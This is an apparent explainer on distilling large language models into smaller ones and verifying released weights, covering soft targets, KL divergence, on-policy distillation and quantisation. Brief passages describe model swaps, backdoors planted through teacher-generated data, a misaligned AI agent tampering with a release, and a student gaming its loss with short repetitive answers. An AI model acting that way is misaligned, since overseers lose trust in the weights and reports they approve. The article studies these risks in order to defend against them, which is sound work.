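# Distilling large language models into smaller ones, and verifying the weights before release

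## Models, weights and releases: the terms needed

Knowledge distillation trains a small machine-learning model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its classical form in 2015, when the main aim was to compress neural networks. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, describe how it then spread to computer vision, scientific modelling and large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

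A distilled language model reaches its users as a set of files. Before that, people and programs generate data, train the student, pick a version, compress it and copy it between machines, and somebody could alter the product at any of these steps. The alteration would be hard to see because the largest files contain only billions of numbers. Google called a model "an uninspectable collection of weights" in the post that launched the first stable version of a library for signing models. Checking that the files are the right ones therefore requires some method other than reading them.

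### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries or more. A program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens. From the tokens so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be positive or negative, and the higher it is, the more likely its token is to come next.

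Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. At each position a transformer condenses the preceding text into a list of numbers called the hidden state, *h*. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) gives the last step of the computation as

$$z = W_u h + b$$

Here *W_u* is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and *b* holds one extra number per token. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies its row with the hidden state entry by entry, adds up the products and then adds the extra number. (Some models leave *b* out, as does the version of this formula in *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025).)

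The softmax formula then turns logits into probabilities. For a token *v* with logit *z_v*,

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{v'})}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the vocabulary has only four tokens:

| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Probability if the logit of "roof" rises to 3 |
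|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 3 | 20.09 | 65.7% | 41.9% |
| floor | 2 | 7.39 | 24.2% | 15.4% |
| roof | 1 | 2.72 | 8.9% | 41.9% |
| idea | −1 | 0.37 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all four would leave the probabilities unchanged, while a gap of 1 always makes one token about 2.72 times as likely as the other. The last column is relevant to tampering, because an edit that raises a single logit changes the probability of every token. The edit doesn't have to change the row for "roof", since a change earlier in the network can alter the hidden state and have the same effect.

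The program that runs the model still has to pick a token. *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the two usual rules, which are to take the token with the highest logit or to draw one at random according to the probabilities. The first rule always continues the example with "mat", while the second picks "roof" about one time in eleven. The program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

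When the program draws at random, it often divides the logits by a number called the temperature before it applies softmax. A temperature of 2 would lower the probability of "mat" to about 47% and raise that of "idea" to about 6%. Developers can set a default temperature in a configuration file that ships with the model, so two copies with identical learned numbers but different defaults can produce noticeably different text.

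### Weights, checkpoints and quantisation

The weights are the learned numbers that, together with the architecture, determine what a model computes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "parameters" as the wider term and "weights" for the strengths of connections inside the network. In everyday use the two words mean the same thing, and both *W_u* and *b* count as weights. An 8-billion-parameter model has 8 billion weights.

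Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment during training. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes developers saving checkpoints at regular intervals. Each one is a complete model that can be run, so developers can restart from a checkpoint after a crash and choose the best version at the end. Checkpoints also give some protection against crude damage to the weights. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that developers routinely record the validation loss, the model's error on text kept out of training, at each checkpoint, so random noise in the weights would show up as a sudden jump. This check would miss a careful attacker who avoided causing such a jump.

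Quantisation means storing the weights with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values and four bits only 16, so most of the weights have to be rounded. In a simple scheme with steps of 0.1 between −0.8 and 0.7, the weights 0.234 and 0.187 would both become 0.2, and nobody could recover the originals from the result. Practical formats lose less precision than this example suggests, because they use a separate scale for each small block of weights.

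Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) uses 2 bytes per weight at 16 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. Eight billion weights therefore take about 16 GB at 16 bits and about 4 GB at 4 bits.

Real files are somewhat larger than their nominal bits per weight imply. The documentation for the *quantize* tool in llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running language models, lists sizes for Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta published in 2024. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 14.96 GiB, or about 16.1 GB. In a popular format labelled 4-bit, it takes up 4.9 GB, because the file averages 4.89 bits per weight. The average is above 4 because the file also stores the scales and keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. NVIDIA likewise quantised only certain layers when it made a 4-bit version of Meta's 405-billion-parameter model.

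The smaller file also makes text generation faster. In the llama.cpp measurements, Llama 3.1 8B generated about 29 tokens per second at 16 bits and 72 in the 4-bit format, though the 4-bit version processed prompts slightly more slowly. The smaller file loses some accuracy. Developers usually measure this loss by perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts a reference text, or by KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

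The result of quantisation depends on more than the original weights. The llama.cpp documentation recommends an "importance matrix", a separate file that guides which weights the tool preserves most precisely, and NVIDIA calibrated its version on a dataset of news articles. Different calibration data, settings or software can produce different 4-bit weights from the same checkpoint, so anyone who later wants to check the conversion will need to know which ones the laboratory used.

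### One release, from teacher to server

Suppose a laboratory has a teacher with 400 billion weights, which take up about 800 GB at 16 bits each. This model is too expensive for most of the uses the laboratory has in mind, so it wants a student with 8 billion weights, a fiftieth of the size, and plans to release a 4-bit version. The example is close to real practice. In 2024 Meta changed its licence to let developers use the outputs of its Llama models, including the 405-billion-parameter one, to improve other models. In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, Willison welcomed the change and remarked that researchers had mostly been ignoring the old restriction anyway.

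The laboratory first runs the teacher on many prompts and stores its outputs, perhaps with the probabilities it gave to each token. This is the generated training data. The student then trains on it, adjusting its weights so that its own next-token probabilities move towards the teacher's. If the training program saves a 16 GB checkpoint every 1,000 steps and stops after 20,000, it produces twenty checkpoints totalling 320 GB.

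The team tests several checkpoints and chooses the one from step 18,000, because the last two do worse on programming questions. An engineer quantises the chosen checkpoint, which shrinks it from 16 GB to about 4 GB. The weights in the new file differ slightly from the ones the team tested.

The engineer releases the weights in a bundle, because they are not a usable product without other files. Meta's folder for Llama 3.1 8B, as listed in the llama.cpp documentation, holds the weights in four large files, with an index showing which file contains each part. It also contains a description of the architecture, default settings for generating text, the tokenizer and its configuration, a licence, a usage policy and a readme. Chat models also need a template, which is the fixed text and markers that the software puts around each user message. Some of these files are only a few kilobytes, but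 altering the tokenizer or template changes the model's input and therefore its answers.

Finally, the laboratory copies the bundle to its serving machines, the computers that answer users' requests, or uploads it to a model hub, a public repository from which anyone can download it. The release pipeline is the series of steps that turns a trained checkpoint into the files that machines serve or users download. An artefact is any file that the pipeline uses or produces, such as a dataset, a checkpoint or a template.

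In this example one organisation does everything, but Google describes an arrangement in which one team trains a large general model, another adapts it and a third builds it into an application. These teams may belong to different companies and share the model through hubs. Each transfer gives someone another chance to tamper with it.

### Unauthorised changes and honest mistakes

A change to an artefact is unauthorised if it is deliberate and no person with authority over the release approved it, regardless of who made it. Banerjee and Aarne name nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations as the main threats to a model's integrity. In the invented release, the culprit might be an outsider with a stolen password, an employee with a grievance, or an AI agent that the laboratory uses to run training jobs.

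The engineer who assembles the bundle, and perhaps the agent, can write to the folder where it sits, but this access does not give them authority to decide what is released. The distinction is harder to apply to senior people. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives can often override security controls and influence the reviews meant to catch them. Whether an executive's change is unauthorised depends on the laboratory's approval rules. A chief technology officer who replaces a file alone has made an unauthorised change if the rules require two named reviewers to approve each release, but not if they let the chief technology officer decide alone. In the second case, a check for unauthorised changes would not flag the replacement.

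An honest mistake is not an unauthorised change, because nobody meant to alter the release. For example, an engineer told to quantise the checkpoint from step 18,000 might pick up the one from step 17,000, or pack last month's tokenizer. An unauthorised change does not have to be malicious. An engineer who knows that the reviewers approved one set of quantisation settings, and switches to a faster set the night before release without asking, has made an unauthorised change with good intentions and possibly in full view of colleagues. Bengio and colleagues define "tampering" more narrowly, as secret interference meant to influence how a system behaves.

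A wrong 16 GB checkpoint can be identical whether someone put it there deliberately or by mistake, so the files alone rarely show which happened. Investigators also need records of who did what, and often need to talk to the people involved. It therefore seems wise to hold a release over any unexplained difference and establish the motive afterwards.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), California's SB 53 classes unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers such an incident has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That part of the definition covers only changes to weights that cause actual harm. A laboratory would act too late if it waited for either condition before investigating a swapped template.

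### What a release has to answer

Anyone about to serve or download the 4-bit student has three questions to ask about it.

Checking that the weights are the approved files guards against substitution. Banerjee and Aarne describe a "model swap", in which an attacker trains a harmful model separately and puts it in place of the legitimate weights. They favour comparing checksums, which are short values computed from a file's contents, and signing checkpoints cryptographically so that a later user can detect a replacement. These methods work for small files as well as large ones, but they don't show whether the approved file should have been approved.

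Verifying weights includes checking that the recorded steps produced them. An attacker who gets in before approval can cause reviewers to approve the wrong weights. For example, if someone adds a dataset to the student's training and keeps it out of the records, the resulting checkpoint can pass through the rest of the pipeline unaltered, with valid signatures at every step. Google states that its guarantee to users depends on the training infrastructure being trustworthy. Testing that assumption requires evidence about the inputs, code and settings, and a way to check that they produce these weights.

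Reviewers need to test whether the files behave as approved, because accurate records do not rule out a bad model. The teacher's stored answers might contain material that plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition is met, and the laboratory could record that dataset accurately without noticing the material. Tests of behaviour can catch some of these problems, but a test that never meets the condition will not trigger the backdoor. Reviewers also have to test the files users will get. If they approved the student on its results at 16 bits, they have yet to see how the 4 GB release behaves.

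## How a small model is trained from a large one

The laboratory in the example has a teacher with 400 billion weights and wants a student with 8 billion. It can run the teacher on any text it likes and train the student to produce similar output. Copying the teacher's weights into the student wouldn't work because the networks have different shapes, so a weight in one has no counterpart in the other.

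### Soft targets and temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, suspected that researchers had neglected training small models from large ones because they thought of a network's knowledge as its weights. If the knowledge is the mapping from inputs to outputs, a network of another size can learn it. Caruana and collaborators had already compressed a large group of models into a single small one, and Hinton and colleagues generalised their method.

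Ordinary training uses hard targets. If the training text reads "The cat sat on the mat", then "mat" is right and every other token is equally wrong. A teacher supplies a soft target, its whole list of probabilities, which in the four-token example runs from 65.7% for "mat" down to 1.2% for "idea". From this one sentence the student can learn that "floor" is also a plausible ending, "roof" a less likely one, and "idea" a very unlikely one. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a BMW photograph. A good classifier will rarely mistake it for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

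The lower probabilities may not explain the whole benefit. Fang and colleagues cite later work suggesting that soft targets also act as regularisation, keeping the student from becoming overconfident in the training labels. If so, some of the improvement comes from this regularisation, and less of it comes from the information in the lower probabilities.

A very confident teacher poses a practical problem. It might give an image of a handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. The ratio between these numbers shows which digit this 2 resembles, but both are so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore raise the temperature, the same setting that programs use when they draw tokens at random. If the teacher's logits are *v* and the temperature is *T*, the softened probability of token *i* is

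$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/T)}$$

For the four-token example this gives:

| Temperature | mat | floor | roof | idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7% | 24.2% | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 47.4% | 28.7% | 17.4% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 34.0% | 27.9% | 22.8% | 15.3% |

The order of the tokens stays the same while the lower ones gain weight. During training the student uses the same temperature, which gives it softened probabilities *q* from its own logits *z*. Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, combines the hard and soft targets:

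$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\left[-\log q_y^{(1)}\right] + \alpha\,T^2\left[-\sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)}\right]$$

The first bracket is the ordinary loss on the correct token *y*, at temperature 1. The second is the cross-entropy between teacher and student, which is lowest when their distributions match. *α* sets the relative weights of the two, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with much less weight on the first. After training, the student's temperature is set back to 1.

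The factor *T*² keeps the balance between the bracketed terms steady, so that changing the temperature does not also change the teacher's influence. The gradient of the soft term with respect to each student logit is (*q_i* − *p_i*)/*T*. Raising the temperature increases the divisor and also brings *q* and *p* closer together, so the gradient shrinks roughly as 1/*T*². If each model's logits are shifted to average zero, the gradient at very high temperatures becomes proportional to the difference between them, *z_i* − *v_i*. Caruana's method, which matched logits directly, is therefore a special case.

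The first test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one, trained in the usual way, made 146. Training the smaller network to also match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20 reduced its errors to 74.

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because one of its learned numbers, the bias for that digit, was far too low. After they corrected this number, the student got 98.6% of the threes right without ever having trained on one, because the soft targets for other digits had conveyed what a 3 looks like. Leaving something out of the training data therefore may not keep it out of the student, which can pick up traits that its training examples don't visibly contain.

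### From single words to whole sentences

A digit classifier gives one answer per image, whereas a language model produces a long series of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, adapted distillation to this case using machine translation. Their word-level version applied the soft-target loss at every word of a human translation. (A temperature of 1 worked best of the three they tried, so high temperatures are not essential.)

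They also wanted the student to match the teacher's preferences among complete sentences. An exact match would require summing over every possible sentence, which no computer can do. As an approximation, they had the teacher translate each training sentence using beam search, which keeps several promising partial sentences and extends them in parallel. The student then trained on the teacher's top-scoring translation as though a person had written it.

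Training a student on only the sentence its teacher chooses worked well for translation, although that sentence accounted for just 1.3% of the teacher's total probability in one measurement on German and English. The best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. It also beat an identical model trained without distillation by 4.2 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when both picked the top word at each step. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) describes the method as ordinary distillation over whole sentences with the temperature close to zero, which sharpens the teacher's probabilities instead of softening them.

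### Three methods and what they need from the teacher

Fine-tuning on teacher text descends directly from this recipe. In the invented release, the laboratory collects prompts and has the 400-billion-parameter teacher answer them. Where it can check the answers, as in mathematics or programming, it discards the wrong ones, which is called rejection sampling. It then trains the student to raise the probability of each token in the remaining answers. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the student's probability for it, so the loss falls from 1.20 to 0.51 as that probability rises from 30% to 60%. This method needs only the teacher's text, so the laboratory can use a teacher available only through another company's interface, or one whose tokenizer differs from the student's, and can shut the teacher down once the answers are saved.

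Logit matching keeps the fixed text but replaces each written token with the teacher's full distribution at that position. It requires access to the teacher's scores and, in its standard form, a vocabulary that both models share. The scores can also take up a lot of storage. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 2 bytes per logit, they take up 200 kilobytes for each token of text, so a billion tokens would need 200 terabytes, 250 times the size of the teacher. To save space, laboratories can keep just the highest few scores at each position or recompute the scores when needed.

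In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text instead of the teacher. The student answers a batch of prompts using its current weights, and any mistakes stay in the text. At each position in an answer, the teacher computes probabilities for the possible next tokens. The training program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, then repeats the process with new prompts. The teacher has to be available throughout training because the student's answers can't be known in advance.

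| Method | Who writes the training text | What the teacher supplies | When the teacher has to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher text | Teacher | Text only | Once, beforehand |
| Logit matching on fixed text | Usually the teacher | Scores for some or all of the vocabulary | Once if the laboratory stores the scores, otherwise during training |
| On-policy distillation | Student | At least the probability of each token the student chose | Throughout training |

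On-policy distillation makes the student hardest to verify later, because the student generates text during training and that text depends on its weights at that moment. The laboratory has to log this text deliberately, whereas it can save a fixed dataset of teacher answers before training starts.

### Why a student needs practice on its own text

Suppose the teacher's answer to 17 × 24 is "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408". In training text like this, every addition follows correct products. When the student generates its own answers after training, it might write "17 × 4 = 58". None of its training examples continue from such an error, so it has not been trained to notice or correct one, and it will probably add 340 and 58.

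*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the analysis of this problem to earlier research on machines that imitate experts. If the imitator errs with probability *ε* at each step on the expert's own path, the worst-case total error over *T* steps (here a length, not a temperature) grows like *εT*². This is because an error at any step can spoil all the steps after it. Adding these up gives about half of *εT*², so doubling the length of an answer can quadruple the total error.

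If a student departs from the teacher's path once per 1,000 tokens on average, it has a 37% chance of writing 1,000 tokens without a departure. For 10,000 tokens, a plausible length for a model that reasons before answering, the chance is about one in 22,000. The formula describes the worst case, and most departures are harmless because a good answer can take many forms. But long answers give a student many chances to produce text its training didn't cover.

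On-policy distillation would give the teacher the student's incorrect "17 × 4 = 58" and have it predict what comes next. According to Song and Zheng, this improves the guarantee only if the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes and the student can learn the corrections, and neither condition holds automatically.

### Forward and reverse KL

Both logit matching and on-policy distillation usually measure the gap between teacher and student by KL divergence, whose value depends on which distribution comes first. With *p* for the teacher and *q* for the student,

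$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Forward KL divergence weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalizes a student that gives low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL divergence weights by the student's probability instead, so the largest penalties are for tokens that the student gives high probability and the teacher gives low probability.

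In this example, only three tokens can follow "The cat sat on the", and the teacher gives "mat" and "rug" equal probability. Student A puts most of its probability on "mat". Student B gives all three tokens the same probability, although the third is a bad choice. The divergences are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| | mat | rug | idea | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
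| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Student A | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.238 | 0.582 |
| Student B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.317 | 0.670 |

B is a much better student than A by forward KL. Nearly all of A's penalty comes from "rug", which contributes 0.49 × log(0.49/0.02), or 1.567, before a small negative term for "mat" reduces the total. A is better by reverse KL because "idea" adds 0.33 × log(0.33/0.02), or 0.925, to B's penalty, while A's underestimate of "rug" adds nothing to its own penalty, since A hardly ever generates that token.

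If the program always picks the most likely token, both students write "mat". If it samples at random, A repeats itself and B writes nonsense a third of the time. I expect most users would prefer A, which helps to explain why reverse KL is popular for students that are too small to copy the teacher exactly. A student that could copy the teacher exactly would score zero on both measures.

The soft-target loss from 2015 amounts to forward KL at a temperature of 1. Its cross-entropy equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which the student can't change. Fine-tuning on text sampled from the teacher also minimises forward KL on average. On-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL, but Song and Zheng stress that the source of the text and the direction of the divergence are separate choices. For example, a laboratory can apply forward KL to text the student wrote.

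Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, found student A's narrowness in real models. On competition mathematics problems, the teacher was seriously undecided about the next token at 18.5% of tokens, but its on-policy student at only 6.8%. This matters in reasoning because such tokens often mark a choice between several workable approaches. To counter the narrowing, they kept reverse KL at every token and added forward KL where the teacher was uncertain. With eight attempts per problem, this raised the share of problems solved by 1.37 to 5.05 percentage points over the baseline, and the largest of the three students gained most.

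### One token, a few tokens or the whole vocabulary

Reverse KL is a sum over the vocabulary, which has 151,646 tokens for the Qwen3 models. Many laboratories avoid the sum by using only the token the student wrote. These single-token estimates are correct on average, but they vary widely. For student A, the estimate is +0.673 when it writes "mat", which is 96% of the time, and −3.199 on the rare occasions when it writes "rug". It takes many samples for the average to approach the true value of 0.582.

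The readings also give little information about which tokens the student should favor instead. When the student writes "mat", the reading shows that its probability for that token is too high. The update then raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to the student's current probabilities, as Song and Zheng explain. Since A gives "rug" and "idea" 2% each, both logits rise by the same amount, although the teacher gives "rug" 49%. A reading would show that A's probability for "rug" is too low only if A wrote "rug".

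A compromise is to compare only the top few tokens, often sixteen, and ignore the rest. Meng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation*, corrected for the omission by adding the single-token comparison whenever the student's token fell outside the selected group. On seven mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter student improved from 21.8% to 40.7% with either older method and to 45.1% with the correction, while the teacher scored 47.7%. They did not test the full-vocabulary method because of the computing resources it requires.

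### DeepSeek-V4 and its ten-odd teachers

DeepSeek (2026) did take on that extra work for DeepSeek-V4, a pair of models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. The company first trained separate experts for areas such as mathematics, programming, following instructions and working as an agent, meaning a model that takes actions with software tools. It fine-tuned each expert on examples from its area, then trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The company then trained a single student from more than ten of these experts by on-policy distillation. This stage replaced the mixed reinforcement learning used to train the previous version.

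The loss is a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences, one for each expert *E_i*:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\right)$$

Here *π_θ* is the student, *N* is the number of experts and *w_i* is the weight the developers give each expert. The student writes the text and is meant to learn from whichever expert suits the task, such as the mathematics expert for mathematics. DeepSeek says it chose to compare the full vocabulary because single-token readings made training noisy and often unstable, but it gives no measurements to support this explanation.

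Storing all the logits from more than ten huge teachers, each with over 100,000 logits per position, would take an unmanageable amount of space, even on disk. DeepSeek therefore stores only each teacher's final hidden state, a much shorter list of numbers, and multiplies it by the teacher's output table *W_u* to compute the logits during training. It also sorts the training examples by teacher so that only one of these tables has to be in a processor's memory at a time.

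Jobs on a large cluster stop and restart often. Discarding unfinished answers and regenerating them would gradually bias the student toward short answers, because these are more likely to finish before an interruption. DeepSeek avoids this by logging every token as the student generates it and resuming from the log.

The purpose here is to merge skills, and the student needn't be smaller than its teachers. The experts were trained from the same kind of base model as the student. Only the invented laboratory, which goes from 400 billion weights to 8 billion, uses distillation in its original sense of compression. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "distilled" whether a model is small or how many teachers it had.

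### What each method recovers and what it damages

Experts were merged on-policy for DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, while Microsoft and StepFun fine-tuned MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash on text from the teachers. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) tested whether on-policy merging is worth the extra compute. They tuned each method separately because a learning rate that suits one can severely harm another's results.

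One of their experiments is relevant to the invented release because it varied the size of the teacher. The student was always Qwen3-1.7B, and its expert teachers had either 1.7 or 8 billion parameters. One group of experts covered mathematics, following instructions and database queries. The other covered three agent tasks: household chores in a text game, online shopping and database queries. "Recovered" is the student's improvement as a percentage of its teachers' improvement over the same starting model. "Elsewhere" is the average change, in points, on benchmarks outside the teachers' areas. Each cell gives the figure for the 1.7B teachers first, then the figure for the 8B teachers.

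| Method | Mixed skills: recovered | Mixed skills: elsewhere | Agent tasks: recovered | Agent tasks: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher text | 94.7% → 92.5% | −6.3 → −9.2 | 98.3% → 99.3% | −5.4 → −14.8 |
| Logit matching on teacher text | 98.2% → 88.6% | −7.7 → −8.4 | 96.8% → 93.0% | −4.1 → −11.7 |
| Student answers within recorded teacher sessions | 97.7% → 80.9% | −6.9 → −3.0 | 96.3% → 78.9% | −2.6 → −1.1 |
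| On-policy distillation | 96.9% → 77.4% | −6.1 → −2.3 | 96.8% → 73.3% | −2.1 → −3.3 |

The choice of method hardly affects how much skill the student recovers when the teacher is the same size. With larger teachers, fine-tuning on their text recovered almost all of the agent skill but lowered the student's score on everything else by 14.8 points. On-policy distillation recovered 73.3% of the agent skill and lowered the score on everything else by 3.3 points. A laboratory that tested only the skills it was trying to transfer would choose fine-tuning and miss the larger loss in other skills.

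The recovery figures for the two teacher sizes have different denominators. The 8B experts were further ahead of the 1.7B starting point, so 77% of their improvement could be more skill than 97% of the smaller experts' improvement. Comparing figures down each column is therefore safer than comparing them across each arrow. The larger teacher is also less than five times the student's size, and I'm not sure how far the pattern extends to the factor of fifty in the invented release.

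On-policy distillation and fine-tuning differ far more in compute than in scores. For an 8-billion-parameter student with teachers of the same size, on-policy distillation used 383 GPU-hours on the mixed skills and 416 on the agent tasks, while fine-tuning used 26 and 18. These figures exclude the one-time compute for generating the teacher's text. Generating the student's text took up most of the on-policy distillation time.

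Xie and colleagues also re-ran four published comparisons that had favoured on-policy distillation, three of which used a single larger teacher. The published advantages ranged from 5.5 to 34.3 points, but they shrank to between 0.1 and 2.8 against better-tuned fine-tuning on filtered teacher answers. Three of the re-runs tuned their settings on the same benchmarks they reported, so the exact scores should be read with some caution. Still, earlier papers often seem to have put less care into the fine-tuning baseline than into on-policy distillation.

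Experts can also be merged by combining their weights arithmetically, which takes even less compute because it requires no training. DeepSeek believes this tends to degrade performance. Xie and colleagues found that it recovered 99.0% of the experts' gains at 8 billion parameters and 87.3% at 1.7 billion, so DeepSeek's objection may apply mainly to small models. Combining weights can't compress a model, because it only works on networks of identical shape.

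### When on-policy distillation stalls

Training can also stall when the teacher is larger than the student. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked seven teacher-student pairs through 200 training updates each. In two pairs, the teacher was a copy of the student that had received further reinforcement learning. These students closed 77.4% and 70.7% of the accuracy gap to their teachers, and the loss fell almost to zero. In the other five pairs, the teacher had more parameters than the student. The loss flattened out early, and the students closed between 13.0% and 47.5% of the gap.

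A run described as a "failure" can still improve the student. A 1.7-billion-parameter student gained the most, 22.8 points, from a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained with reinforcement learning, even though the student's loss levelled off with more than half of the gap remaining.

In the stalled runs that Zhao and colleagues examined most closely, the gradient, which determines how the training program changes each weight, had become weak while most of the disagreement with the teacher remained. Their estimate of the learning signal fell about tenfold while over 60% of the loss remained. They don't claim to know why. They proved that training should succeed if the teacher is close enough to the student and has the same architecture. This fits the two good runs but is of little use to a laboratory whose teacher is fifty times larger than its student.

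An earlier group had fixed failing runs by first fine-tuning the student on text from the teacher. Zhao and colleagues tried this with two larger teachers, but it did not raise accuracy, which was 40.2% and 22.6% with the extra step and 42.7% and 22.7% without it. In the one student they tested, comparing the full vocabulary instead of only the top sixteen tokens also made little difference, so the sixteen-token shortcut probably isn't the cause of the problem.

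Across all these runs, successful or not, the student's weights changed by less than 0.1%. Xie and colleagues found changes below 0.7% in the part of the network they measured, while the typical length of answers shifted by 20% or more. Two checkpoints whose weights differ only slightly can therefore behave differently.

### When the teacher can't read the student's work

Training can also fail when the teacher cannot recover from the student's mistakes. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter student begin solutions to competition problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. As the student's part grew longer, the teacher reached the right answer less often and was less confident about the next token. It stayed much more confident when continuing its own text, which suggests that the student's drift, rather than length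 alone, caused the decline.

When the teacher spreads its probability thinly over many tokens, the student learns almost nothing from it. The student then goes uncorrected late in its answers and continues to drift. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that raising the maximum length of the student's training answers from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens improved results. The benefit levelled off at around 16,000 tokens, and results got worse at 39,000.

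The fix looks one step ahead. At positions where the student is uncertain, the training program checks how confident the teacher would be after each of the student's leading candidates, and rewards the candidates that keep the teacher confident. These positions make up between a tenth and a quarter of the total, so the extra computation is manageable. A 7-billion-parameter student gained 2.57 points on average over six benchmarks, and 4.92 points on the 2026 edition of one mathematics competition with answers of up to 39,000 tokens.

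My main doubt about the method is that it rewards confidence, and a teacher can be confident but wrong. Song and Zheng report that a teacher's confidence did not consistently predict its reliability in tests on programming and mathematics. They also describe a teacher that began to favour a student's wrong answer over the right one after it was given more of the student's faulty reasoning.

Other methods train the teacher further or limit when it is used. Prep-OPD trains the teacher on the beginnings of student answers before distillation starts, so that it learns to continue from them. SCOUT repeats such training as the student changes. TGOPD has the teacher attempt each problem first, and uses reinforcement learning instead if the teacher does badly. A higher threshold for the teacher's performance keeps out more unreliable guidance but leaves the teacher fewer problems to guide, so results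 also get worse if developers set it too high.

Song and Zheng note that, without safeguards, a student can also lower reverse KL by learning to write short, repetitive or meaningless answers to which the teacher assigns high probability. The usual safeguards are to let the teacher influence some of the sampled text and to adjust the loss for length. Such a run would look successful from the loss curve alone, so a laboratory also has to read and test the student's answers.

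## Why laboratories make small models from large ones

A laboratory pretrains a model once, but it pays for computation on every token users send and the model writes back. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, note that running the model, called inference, typically ends up costing much more than pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A laboratory with a good 400-billion-parameter model therefore has a strong reason to serve a smaller one.

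### What each token costs

A dense model uses every weight to process each token. The computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running total, so each token takes roughly 2 operations per weight. In the invented release, the teacher needs about 800 billion operations per token and the student about 16 billion, one fiftieth as many.

This rule leaves out the computation that relates each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. Busbridge and colleagues use a longer formula because this computation is a significant part of the total for small models that process long texts. The rule also overstates the computation for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, although the machine still needs memory for all of them.

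The laboratory has to spread the teacher's 800 GB over many processors. The student's 16 GB can fit on one, and the 4 GB release fits on an ordinary laptop or a phone with enough memory. Quantising the teacher to 4 bits would still leave it at 200 GB. A model on the user's device also works without an internet connection and adds nothing to the laboratory's server bill.

Size also affects how long users wait. To write an answer for one user, a machine has to read all the weights from memory for each new token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. If the hardware reads 1,000 GB per second, one pass through the teacher's weights takes 0.8 seconds, so the user gets at most 1.25 tokens per second. The limit is about 62 tokens per second for the 16-bit student and 250 for the 4-bit version. A phone that reads 50 GB per second could write about 12 tokens per second with the 4-bit student.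 Servers can share each pass among many users, and splitting a model across processors makes each pass faster, but the laboratory has to pay for the extra processors.

### When distillation pays for itself

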